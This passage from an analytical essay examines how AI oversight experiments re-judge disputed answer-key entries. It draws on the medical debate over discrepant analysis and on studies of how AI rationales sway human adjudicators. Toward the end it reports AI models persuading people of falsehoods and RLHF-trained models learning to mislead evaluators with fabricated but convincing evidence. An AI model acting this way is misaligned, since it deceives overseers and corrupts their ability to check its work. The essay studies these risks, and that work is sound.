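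In GPQA, the writer of the disputed answer supplies the argument, as the assistant would in an adjudication. GPQA guarded against mere persuasion in two ways. Checkers committed to an answer before they read the explanation, and a change of mind counted only if the checker's own comments revealed that the checker had made a mistake. Without the explanations, many of these mistakes would have looked like faults in the questions.

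Even so, a specialist can accept an explanation and miss errors in the question. In one question about quantum computing, a checker admitted to a careless mistake and praised the question. A second checker noticed that the question misused a technical term, and one of its formulas also contained an error. The intended answer was still identifiable, so the first checker may have been right to accept it. GPQA's creators didn't measure how often checkers agreed with a writer who was wrong.

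### Medical panels that see the test result

When no single test can settle who has a disease, medical researchers sometimes have a panel of experts diagnose each patient from many kinds of information, and some let the panel see the result of the test under study. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. Of the 53 that reported what, if anything, they had hidden from the panel, 21 gave it all the available patient data and 23 withheld the result of the test under study.

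Bertens and colleagues warn that showing the panel the result risks incorporation bias, but that withholding it may lead to more misdiagnoses. The same trade-off applies to showing an adjudicator the assistant's rationale, although a medical panel usually has a patient's history, an examination and other tests to weigh against the result. If an adjudicator has only the question, the key and the rationale, the rationale is likely to have more influence.

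Two of the studies used *staged unblinding*. The panel first made a diagnosis without the result of the test under study, then saw the result and made a second diagnosis. Comparing the two diagnoses shows how much the result influenced the panel, but not whether it made the diagnosis more accurate.

Panels have other safeguards. Members can record their own diagnosis before they discuss a case, and researchers can present some cases a second time to see whether the panel reaches the same conclusion. Researchers can also wait for follow-up evidence, which can expose a mistake that the doctors and the test originally shared. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* concerns fainting, which has no independent reference standard. In that study, three specialists reviewed all the available information, including long-term follow-up, on patients whose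 earlier diagnoses didn't match.

Some researchers show the panel only part of what the tool produced. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of a medical app in urgent care, a committee of general practitioners read the app's summary of each patient's history, but researchers removed all diagnoses and proposed treatments from the file. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of several tests for an ear condition, withheld those tests' results from its experts to prevent incorporation bias. It made an exception for tympanometry, a test of how the eardrum responds to pressure, because ear specialists already use it routinely.

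These choices increasingly affect AI. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviews 318 studies and classes the test in 97 of them as a software tool, such as an AI system. It also finds that studies often omit key facts about how their panels worked, which can hide sources of bias. People can also sway a panel. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns about "strong personalities" in meetings where experts must reach a consensus.

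### When adjudicators cannot judge the argument

The case for showing adjudicators the assistant's arguments is weakest in its assumption that they can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose that reading the rationale raises the correct-overturn rate by Δa and the false-overturn rate by Δb. As before, p is the share of disputes in which the overseer is right. Adjudicators who read the rationale will then decide more disputes correctly only if:

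p × Δa > (1 − p) × Δb

If the overseer is right in a quarter of the disputes, the rationale helps only if it raises the correct-overturn rate by more than three times as much as the false-overturn rate. It can help even if it raises the false-overturn rate by twice as much as the correct-overturn rate when the overseer is right in three quarters of the disputes. Showing the rationale is therefore more likely to help when the key is poor, but researchers don't know how poor it is until someone has judged the disputes reliably.

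The value of an argument also depends on how much the adjudicator knows. An adjudicator who would have found the error anyway gains nothing from the assistant's explanation. One who knows very little about the subject may badly need the explanation, but is also least able to notice if it is wrong. Arguments help most between these extremes, when adjudicators overlook an error but can recognise it once someone points it out. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, labelers found some flaws in summaries only with the AI's help, which suggests that such errors are common in summaries. They may be rarer in questions where the assistant knows much more than the adjudicator. Experiments with deliberately misleading arguments test what happens when people can't rely on their own knowledge.

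Adding adjudicators won't necessarily solve the problem. When several people judge a question independently, a majority vote cancels out some of their mistakes. But if they all read the same plausible but unsound rationale, they may all make the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues have a similar concern that AI critics may remove some human biases from training data but introduce new ones, which could make the trained model worse if they are consistent across labels.

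## The case against re-judging only the disputed answers

The first two positions differ on what adjudicators should read, while the third is about which answers they should re-judge. Adjudicators usually re-judge only the disputed answers. Critics of discrepant analysis think this distorts the score, even if the adjudicator is an expert who has seen nothing the assistant wrote.

When the overseer's answer differs from the key, it is initially marked wrong, and re-judging can only change the mark to correct or leave it as it is. Answers that match the key are already marked correct and are not re-judged. Re-judging only the disputed answers can therefore raise the overseer's score but never lower it, however good or bad the adjudicators are.

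Medical researchers argued about this in the late 1990s, when new tests for chlamydia seemed better than the standard used to judge them.

### The controversy over chlamydia tests

The standard test for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, used to be culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. Culture rarely gives a false positive, but it needs living bacteria and misses many infections. Newer tests copy the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect, so in theory they can detect a single organism. *Molecular Diagnosis of Sexually Transmitted Chlamydia trachomatis in the United States*, a review, concludes that culture is far less sensitive than these DNA tests, regardless of the conditions in which the specimen is transported to the laboratory.

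Culture was therefore a poor standard for judging DNA tests. When a DNA test found an infection that culture had missed, the study counted a false alarm. Discrepant analysis was an attempt to correct this. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, describe how it works:

1. The laboratory tests every specimen with both culture and the new test.
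2. It runs one or more further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture.
3. If the further tests confirm the new test's result, the researchers reclassify the patient as infected.
4. They recalculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

Each reclassified patient changes from a false alarm to a correct detection, so the new test's measured sensitivity and specificity can only improve, even if the further tests are worthless. In an example from the debate, 40 specimens were positive on the new test and negative in culture. If the researchers tossed a coin for each one instead of retesting it, about 20 would become "true" positives. Sensitivity would rise from 91.2% to 92.1%, and specificity from 95.2% to 97.5%.

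Hadgu criticised discrepant analysis in a 1997 article, and Green and colleagues defended part of the method the next year. They compared its bias with the bias from using culture alone, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. For specificity, they found that the bias from discrepant analysis was small and generally less than the bias from culture. The estimates of sensitivity were less reliable.

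For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70 of the infections and raises no false alarms. The new test detects 90 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 uninfected people. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the new test detects 63 of the 70 infections that culture detected and 27 of the 30 that culture missed.

| Standard for judging the new test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
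|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 99% |
| Culture alone | 90% | 96.1% |
| Culture, with a perfect further test on the 36 disputed specimens | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Culture, with a further test that repeats the new test's errors | 93.4% | 100% |

When culture is the standard, 27 real infections count as false alarms, and the perfect further test corrects all of them. It doesn't correct the three infections that both tests missed, because nobody tests those people again. Three people among about 900 hardly affect specificity, but they matter more for sensitivity, which depends on only about 100 infected people.

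The last row of the table describes a real danger, because researchers often used one DNA test to confirm another. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001) compared two DNA tests with culture in 1,138 men without symptoms. When the result of one DNA test was disputed, the tests they used to confirm it included the other DNA test. If stray genetic material contaminates a specimen, both DNA tests may give the same false positive.

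Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence. Using a typical published example, Hadgu argued that the method is biased and can overstate both sensitivity and specificity by a clinically important amount. Hadgu also considered the method unscientific in principle, because a new test should play no part in deciding who is infected, but in discrepant analysis its result determines which patients can be reclassified.

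This second objection also applies to experiments with AI assistants. The assistant influences the overseer's answers, and those answers determine which entries in the key an adjudicator may change. Hiding the assistant's output from the adjudicator doesn't remove this influence.

### What the statisticians concluded

Green and colleagues asked whether discrepant analysis was less biased than using culture alone, while Hadgu asked whether it was a valid way to measure accuracy at all, so both could be partly right. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the method's bias was usually upward. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, agreed that discrepant analysis always gives higher figures than the original comparison, but showed that either set may be closer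 to the truth.

In an invented example from Hawkins and colleagues, discrepant analysis happens to be more accurate than using an imperfect standard alone. A new test has a sensitivity of 90% against the imperfect standard, and an estimated 95.6% once a perfect test has checked specimens of every kind. Discrepant analysis, which uses the perfect test only on the disagreements, would give 98.6% from the same data. That is too high, but it is closer to 95.6% than the original 90% is.

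The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example of how retesting only the disagreements can overstate a test's accuracy. A new test and an older one give the same result for 211 of 220 people. A perfect third test, run only on the other nine, matches the new test eight times. Counting those eight as agreements raises the total to 219, or 99.5%, but the new test was right about only 212 people, or 96.4%, because both tests were wrong about seven of the people they agreed on.

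The effect on sensitivity is larger, because six of those seven were ill and both tests had been negative for them. The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%. It appears to be 90.9% when judged by the older test alone, and 97.8% after the disagreements are resolved.

The FDA sided with the critics in guidance that isn't legally binding. It knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by re-testing only the disagreements, even if the further test is perfect. It calls this method, discrepant analysis, "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard.

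Some researchers still use discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the disputed results. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study in Chinese hospitals, used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements between two commercial tests. On urine specimens, sequencing agreed with the Xpert test in only 3 of 11 chlamydia disputes, yet the Xpert test's sensitivity "after discrepant resolution" was 100%. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, warns that discrepant analysis may have inflated the published accuracy of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests.

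A later method removed the new test from the standard. Researchers ran four other combinations of test and specimen on each patient and counted the patient as infected if at least two were positive. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) found in simulations that this method could also produce highly biased figures, so a standard can be inaccurate even when it excludes the new test.

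### How re-judging disputes changes an overseer's score

The same reasoning gives a formula for AI oversight experiments. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The key is wrong on a share e of the questions, and the overseer is wrong on a share w. Assume for now that their errors are unrelated, so the overseer is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong. With 1,000 questions, e = 10% and w = 20%, there are four groups:

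| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer right** | 720 agreements | 80 disputes |
| **Overseer wrong** | 180 disputes | 20 agreements |

As before, a is the correct-overturn rate and b is the false-overturn rate. If the researchers count every overturned dispute as a correct answer, then:

revised score = (1 − e)(1 − w) + ew + a × e(1 − w) + b × (1 − e)w

The terms correspond to the four groups:

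- (1 − e)(1 − w) is the share of questions that both the overseer and the key get right.
- ew is the share that both get wrong. With only two options they must have chosen the same wrong answer, so the overseer gets a mark and no adjudicator sees the question.
- a × e(1 − w) is the share on which the overseer is right, the key is wrong, and the adjudicator overturns the key.
- b × (1 − e)w is the share on which the key is right and the adjudicator overturns it anyway.

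The overseer's true accuracy is 1 − w. Subtracting it from the revised score gives the bias:

bias = ew − (1 − a) × e(1 − w) + b × (1 − e)w

False overturns and undeserved marks for shared errors raise the score, while errors in the key that the adjudicators fail to correct lower it. Perfect adjudicators have a = 1 and b = 0, which removes the last two terms but leaves ew, a bias that comes entirely from the choice of which questions to re-judge.

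The overseer in the example has a true accuracy of 80%, and the score depends on the adjudicators as follows:

| Adjudication | a | b | Correct overturns | False overturns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the key stands | – | – | 0 | 0 | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 82% |
| Good at spotting errors in the key, but too ready to overturn it | 95% | 30% | 76 | 54 | 87% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 40 | 90 | 87% |
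| Always follows the AI, whose answer the overseer gave | 100% | 100% | 80 | 180 | 100% |

The adjudicators in the third row decide 202 of the 260 disputes correctly and coin flips would decide about 130 correctly, yet both produce a score of 87%. Adjudicators who never wrongly overturn the key but miss a quarter of its errors would by luck produce exactly the correct score of 80%, because the 20 errors they miss offset the 20 undeserved marks.

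### When re-judging is better than doing nothing

In this example, perfect adjudicators bring the score closer to the truth, from six points too low to two points too high, but that isn't always the case. The bias is −e(1 − 2w) without re-judging and ew with perfect adjudicators. Perfect re-judging therefore helps only if the overseer is wrong on less than a third of the questions. The key's error rate affects the size of both biases but not which is larger.

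Non-experts often do worse than that. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, non-experts who had read a debate still chose the wrong one of two statements about 42% of the time. If their key had contained unrelated errors, leaving it unchanged would have given a more accurate score than perfectly re-judging the disputed answers.

Real adjudicators also overturn some correct entries in the key. If they catch 95% of the key's errors in the 1,000-question example, re-judging beats leaving the key alone only when the false-overturn rate is below about 24%. Reading the assistant's arguments may raise or lower that rate.

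Researchers often care less about one overseer's exact score than about the difference between two, such as a person working alone and one with an assistant. When the key is wrong on 10% of questions and the same a and b apply to both overseers, a real difference of 10 points appears as:

- 8 points with no re-judging
- 9 points with perfect adjudicators
- about 6 points with a = 95% and b = 30%
- 4 points with a coin toss

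Perfect re-judging makes the comparison more accurate, but adjudicators who overturn too readily make it less accurate than no re-judging would. But a and b may well differ between the two overseers. For example, if the assisted overseer submits more persuasive reasons, false overturns will favor that overseer.

### Deleting the overturned questions

Researchers may prefer to delete a question once an adjudicator has ruled against the key. This seems more cautious, since the overseer doesn't gain a mark. But the question no longer counts against the overseer either, so the score still rises:

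| Adjudication | Questions deleted | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 920 | 740/920 = 80.4% |
| a = 95%, b = 30% | 130 | 870 | 740/870 = 85.1% |
| Coin toss | 130 | 870 | 740/870 = 85.1% |
| Always follows the AI | 260 | 740 | 740/740 = 100% |

With perfect adjudicators, deletion comes remarkably close to the true accuracy of 80%, because two errors nearly cancel out. The overseer keeps 20 undeserved marks but loses the chance to earn 80 deserved ones. If the overseer's errors and the key's are unrelated, the remaining bias is:

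e × w² / [1 − e(1 − w)]

In the example, the bias is about 0.4 percentage points if the researchers delete the questions and 2 points if they re-mark them. Deletion is therefore better when adjudicators almost never overturn a correct key.

When they do, deletion gives little protection. With a = 95% and b = 30%, it removes 54 questions on which the key was right and the overseer was wrong, which are the mistakes the experiment was supposed to count.

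Deletion also changes what the test measures. Questions that the key's writer got wrong are probably harder than average, so deleting them is likely to make the test easier. If researchers delete different questions for different overseers, the scores are also no longer comparable, though deleting the same questions for everyone avoids that.

### When the assistant and the key share errors

The calculations so far assume that the overseer's errors are unrelated to the key's, but in practice they may well be related. The assistant may have learned from the same textbooks as the expert who wrote the key, and if its training data included a faulty key, it may repeat that key's errors. An overseer who trusts the assistant then repeats them too.

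Suppose the overseer is still wrong on 200 of the 1,000 questions and the key on 100, but the number they both get wrong varies. Perfect adjudicators re-judge every dispute. The overseer's true accuracy is 80% in every row:

| Errors in the key that the overseer repeats | Disputes in which the overseer is right | Score before re-judging | Score after re-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70% | 80% |
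| 20 (unrelated errors) | 80 | 74% | 82% |
| 50 | 50 | 80% | 85% |
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

With perfect adjudicators, the bias is the share of questions that the overseer and the key both get wrong. In the last row, the adjudicators correctly uphold the key in all 100 disputes. The researchers might take this as evidence that the key is excellent, although it is wrong on a tenth of the questions. A review of disputes will find fewer of the key's mistakes the more closely the assistant's mistakes resemble them.

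Such errors occurred on two X-rays where Baltay and colleagues' classifier and repository both missed osteoarthritis. When students agreed with the classifier on these images, there was no dispute, and the researchers found the errors only because their panel graded every image.

Questions with more than two options reduce this bias, because two wrong answers need not match. If there are four options and people choose evenly among the three wrong ones, they will agree on only about 7 of the 20 questions that both get wrong in the original example. The other 13 become disputes in which neither side is right, so adjudicators need to be able to reject both answers. In practice, wrong answers tend to cluster because question writers include tempting ones.

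### Benchmark labels corrected only where AI judges disputed them

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example from AI evaluation. JEV is a commercial AI system that chooses between given answers without explaining its choice. The researchers compared it with GPT-6 and other AI judges by scoring each one's verdicts against the labels of existing benchmarks. JEV and GPT-6 took the place of a human overseer, since their verdicts were scored against labels that might be wrong.

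To find out how much label errors affected the results, the researchers took 990 items from three benchmarks and re-judged all 163 on which JEV or GPT-6 contradicted the label, along with 20 controls on which both judges matched it. A team member decided each of these items without seeing the labels or either judge's verdict. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, then judged the same items, and one of the researchers settled the 39 on which the two disagreed. Humans made all the final decisions without having seen JEV's or GPT-6's output on the items.

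The corrections made the largest difference on HaluEval, a benchmark that asks whether a piece of evidence supports an answer. JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the label on 26 of the 240 HaluEval items, and the human reviewers sided with them on 24. The researchers then recalculated both scores:

| HaluEval labels | JEV | GPT-6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.7% | JEV ahead by 0.8 points |
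| Corrected on disputed items | 95.8% | 98.3% | GPT-6 ahead by 2.5 points |

The corrected scores are uncertain because the reviewers checked only six of the 204 items, out of 240, on which both judges had matched the label. All six labels were correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of more than a third. If just 10 of the 204 labels were wrong, JEV's score would fall to about 91.7% and GPT-6's to 94.2%.

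The errors might also be much rarer. The reviewers found 28 wrong labels on the disputed items, or about 12% of the 240. If GPT-6's mistakes were as rare as its corrected score implies and unrelated to the label errors, the two would coincide on less than one item on average. The corrected scores are therefore accurate only if the judges and the labels seldom share errors. Li and colleagues cannot rule out that JEV saw benchmark items during training, which could cause shared errors.

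The difference between the judges' scores is much more reliable. Each item has only two options, so whenever JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, one of them contradicted the label, and the review covered that item. They gave the same answer on every item outside the review, so correcting any of those labels would change both scores equally. GPT-6 leads by 2.5 points whether or not the 10 hypothetical errors exist.

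The same is true of JudgeBench, a benchmark of harder questions. The judges disagreed on 69 of its 350 items, and the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57, with JEV on one, and with neither on 11. GPT-6's lead grew from 14.6 points to 16.0. This result still depends on the reviewers' judgment, but not on whether the unchecked labels are correct.

Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about chlamydia tests. They argued that relative measures, such as the ratio of two tests' sensitivities, are less prone to bias when researchers confirm only some of the disagreements. Infections that every test missed lower both tests' true sensitivity in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

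Li and colleagues use the original labels for their main results, describe the corrected scores as a check on how much label errors matter, and say that the review wasn't a random audit. The critics' objection would, however, apply to anyone who quoted 98.3% as GPT-6's accuracy on HaluEval.

Using two judges to raise disputes also made the review more likely to find errors. In the 1,000-question example, one overseer repeats 20 of the key's errors, but two such overseers whose mistakes were unrelated would both repeat only four. AI judges may give less protection than this because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three other AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Human overseers who use the same assistant could also share mistakes.

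### The cost of reviewing every answer

People who re-judge only the disputes can reply that reviewing everything takes too much work. In the 1,000-question example, adjudicators would have to examine 740 agreements as well as 260 disputes, and they would find only 20 more errors in the key. If each question takes a specialist an hour, this would add 740 hours.

If the aim is to repair the key, it makes sense to start with the disputes. Perfect adjudicators who check the 260 disputes find 80 of the key's 100 errors, whereas checking 260 random questions would reveal about 26. The critics' argument is compatible with this use. They object when researchers then recalculate the overseer's score as if the other 740 entries in the key had also been checked.

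Researchers who can review only the disputes can report the results without revising the score. The FDA recommends publishing the original comparison and listing the outcomes of any re-tested disagreements separately. In the example, researchers would report that the overseer matched the key on 740 questions, and that adjudicators sided with the overseer in 80 disputes and with the key in 180. If the adjudicators make no mistakes, the overseer is 10 percentage points less accurate than the key, because when the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong. The overseer's own accuracy remains unknown until someone estimates how often the key is wrong.

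Checking a random sample of the agreements can supply that estimate with less work than a full review. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, sampling from every kind of agreement and disagreement required 800 of the expensive tests, while reaching the same precision without sorting patients this way would have required 1,450. The saving depends on the study, and FDA warned in its 2003 draft guidance that the necessary sample can be so large that testing everything would be simpler.

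## Do the AI's arguments lead adjudicators to the truth or to the AI's answer?

Whichever answers researchers re-judge, they must also decide whether adjudicators will read the assistant's rationale. The rationale may help adjudicators catch errors in the answer key, but it may also persuade them to accept the assistant's answer when it is wrong. Both can happen at once, so the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

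### How much a rationale has to help

As explained earlier, showing rationales makes adjudicators' verdicts more accurate overall only if:

rise in correct-overturn rate (a) × share of disputes in which the overseer is right > rise in false-overturn rate (b) × share of disputes in which the key is right

In the 1,000-question example, the overseer is right in 80 of the 260 disputes and the key is right in 180. The rates in this table are invented for illustration:

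| | Rationale withheld | Rationale shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-overturn rate, a | 70% | 95% |
| False-overturn rate, b | 10% | 30% |
| Errors in the key corrected | 56 | 76 |
| Sound answers overturned | 18 | 54 |
| Disputes decided correctly | 218 (84%) | 202 (78%) |
| Overseer's score (true accuracy 80%) | 81.4% | 87% |

With the rationale, the adjudicators catch 20 more errors in the key but overturn 36 more of its correct answers, so their verdicts get worse even though the overseer's score goes up. The key is right in 2.25 times as many disputes as the overseer is, so a 25-point rise in a improves the verdicts only if b rises by less than about 11 points.

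Better verdicts don't guarantee a more accurate score, either. If the rationale raised a to 95% and left b at 10%, the adjudicators would decide 92% of the disputes correctly, but the score would be 83.4%, further from the true 80% than before. This is because fewer missed errors would be left to offset the overseer's undeserved marks.

### How rationales can exaggerate the benefit of assistance

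Many experiments compare overseers who have an assistant with overseers who don't. Unassisted overseers have no AI rationale to pass on, so the adjudicators judge their disputes without one. If these overseers are 70% accurate and the adjudicators' rates are those in the "withheld" column, they score 73.6%. Assisted overseers, who are 80% accurate, score 87% if adjudicators read the AI rationales they pass on. The assistant then appears to add 13.4 points of accuracy, although it adds only 10.

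If the adjudicators had read no rationales for either group, the measured benefit would have been 7.8 points, which is too low. If they read rationales for only one group, the underestimate becomes an overestimate. Even if the assistant left its users' accuracy unchanged at 70%, they would score about 81% when adjudicators read its rationales, and the assistant would appear to add 7 points.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that an AI's suggestions to human labelers raised its own score. In the study, 410 crowd workers labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw none. The researchers accepted a label if at least three of five workers chose it, then scored the models against the accepted labels. The models scored significantly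 higher when the workers had seen the suggestions.

Workers who saw suggestions failed basic comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't, so they hadn't simply stopped reading. But they saw only suggested labels, with no arguments. Reasonable people can also disagree about which themes an excerpt contains, so researchers can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase was undeserved without using questions that have known answers.

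### What people do with right and wrong explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 worked without help. Another group read an explanation in which ChatGPT used passages from Wikipedia to argue that the claim was true or that it was false. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

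ChatGPT's explanations raised the workers' accuracy from 59% to 74%. When ChatGPT was right, workers who read its explanation were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for those without help. When it was wrong, reading its explanation lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, which is worse than chance.

The explanations raised a by 26 points and b by 14. With effects of that size, an explanation improves verdicts if the AI is right in more than 14/(26 + 14), or 35%, of cases. ChatGPT easily met this condition in the experiment. The overseer in the 1,000-question example would narrowly miss it, because it is right in only 31% of the disputes.

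A much larger study found a worse tradeoff. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive AI behavior and checking facts. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers randomized the order of the answers and hid the model's confidence in them, hoping that raters would defer to its top answer less often.

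Each group's answer was the most common one among its three raters. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without assistance and 20.6% with it. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with assistance. At these rates, assistance raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and overall accuracy was slightly lower with assistance (61.7%) than without it (62.5%).

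With the rationales, raters were much less likely to correct the model, which is the main reason to have human overseers, even though the overall figures were almost the same. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Also, on some tasks the assistant couldn't search the web but the version of Sonnet that sorted the questions could, so raters didn't always see the answer used to classify their question.

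### Adding an argument to an answer

These two experiments compare AI help with no help, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's verdict from the effect of its reasons. An adjudicator usually knows which two answers are in dispute, so it would be closer to the adjudicator's situation to compare people who see only the AI's answer with people who also see an argument for it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati made this comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), with 125 high-school graduates and problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, as correct or incorrect.

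Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation that argued the answer was right raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. This is a net improvement, since acceptance rose by 13.6 points for correct answers and only 3.8 points for wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 3.8-point increase could easily be chance.

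Whether people found an explanation helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people in the group that read the AI's full reasoning rated it as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were right.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI-written explanations helped people answer questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT), both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an AI-written explanation, those figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less, raising accuracy to 55.5%.

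The type of question may explain this success. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. The same was true of the logic puzzle and the star problem described earlier. A physics exam problem, however, requires knowledge that the reader may not have.

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, described earlier, gave a less favorable result. It used sentences on which the assistant was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. When the assistant was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters, but lower accuracy when it was wrong roughly cancelled out this gain. When the assistant was wrong, showing the verdict alone did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but adding either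 the evidence and reasoning or a confidence score did.

This supports those who would withhold the assistant's rationale from adjudicators, because here the argument did harm that the answer alone did not. It also gives the other side some support, because the assistant's search results and quotations, when shown alone, helped and did no harm.

### When the reader sees both sides

An adjudicator may also have an argument for the key's answer. Si and colleagues tested something similar by having ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. When ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, workers who read both arguments were 56% accurate, compared with 35% for those who read only that explanation. When the one-sided explanation was right, workers who read both arguments were less accurate, at 73% compared with 87%.

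Palod and colleagues also tried arguments for and against the AI's answer. Participants who saw these accepted a larger share of the correct answers (67.7%) and a smaller share of the wrong ones (46.9%) than people who saw no argument. A summary of the AI's reasoning also improved both figures, but by less (66.0% and 51.0%). The groups were small.

The most encouraging result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. Their accuracy was 60% with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser that had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with two AI debaters arguing for opposite answers.

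In further tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one a judge was most likely to accept. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard two debaters. When both sides argued well, the side defending the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same word limit, but in adjudication the assistant may have a polished rationale while the answer key has only a line or two of explanation.

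Their judges also had unusually good evidence. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, so a debater could prove that a sentence was in the story. Carro and colleagues gave debaters no hidden text to quote in the experiment described earlier, in which debate helped people but a single adviser did not. With the single adviser, accuracy was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

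The true side doesn't always have an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it. A later correction undid the change in belief, which suggests that a reader who hears only one side is most at risk.

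Jain and colleagues also tested a debate, showing raters two complete outputs from their assistant that reached opposite verdicts. The debate had no significant effect, whether the assistant's usual verdict was right or wrong, possibly because the raters ignored both outputs.

The following table shows how much each type of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of cases in which the AI must be right for the help to improve accuracy overall.

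| Help | Compared with | AI right | AI wrong | AI must be right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation (Si and colleagues) | No help | +26 | −14 | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides (Si and colleagues) | No help | +12 | +7 | Any share |
| Up to three answers with rationales (Shi and colleagues) | No help | +7.3 | −16.1 | 69% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | No help | +8.0 | +2.5 | Any share |
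| One-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | AI's answer alone | +13.6 | −3.8 | 22% |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | AI's answer alone | +7.3 | +7.3 | Any share |
| Explanation of LSAT answer (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance*) | AI's answer alone | +26.7 | +20.0 | Any share |

The thresholds vary too widely to support a general rule about showing rationales. They do suggest that one-sided arguments are riskiest when the AI is often wrong, and that readers are safer when they can check the argument against something, such as a quotation or an opposing argument.

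### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

A false-overturn rate measured with one model may underestimate the rate for the next. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards outputs that people would approve of. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each piece of code.

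The training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. Counting only cases in which the model was wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of its outputs rose as follows:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
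| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and fabricated more believable evidence.

This removes a clue that readers depend on. When workers in Si and colleagues' study saw through a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. A developer could unintentionally produce the same change by training an assistant on scores from adjudicators who read its rationales.

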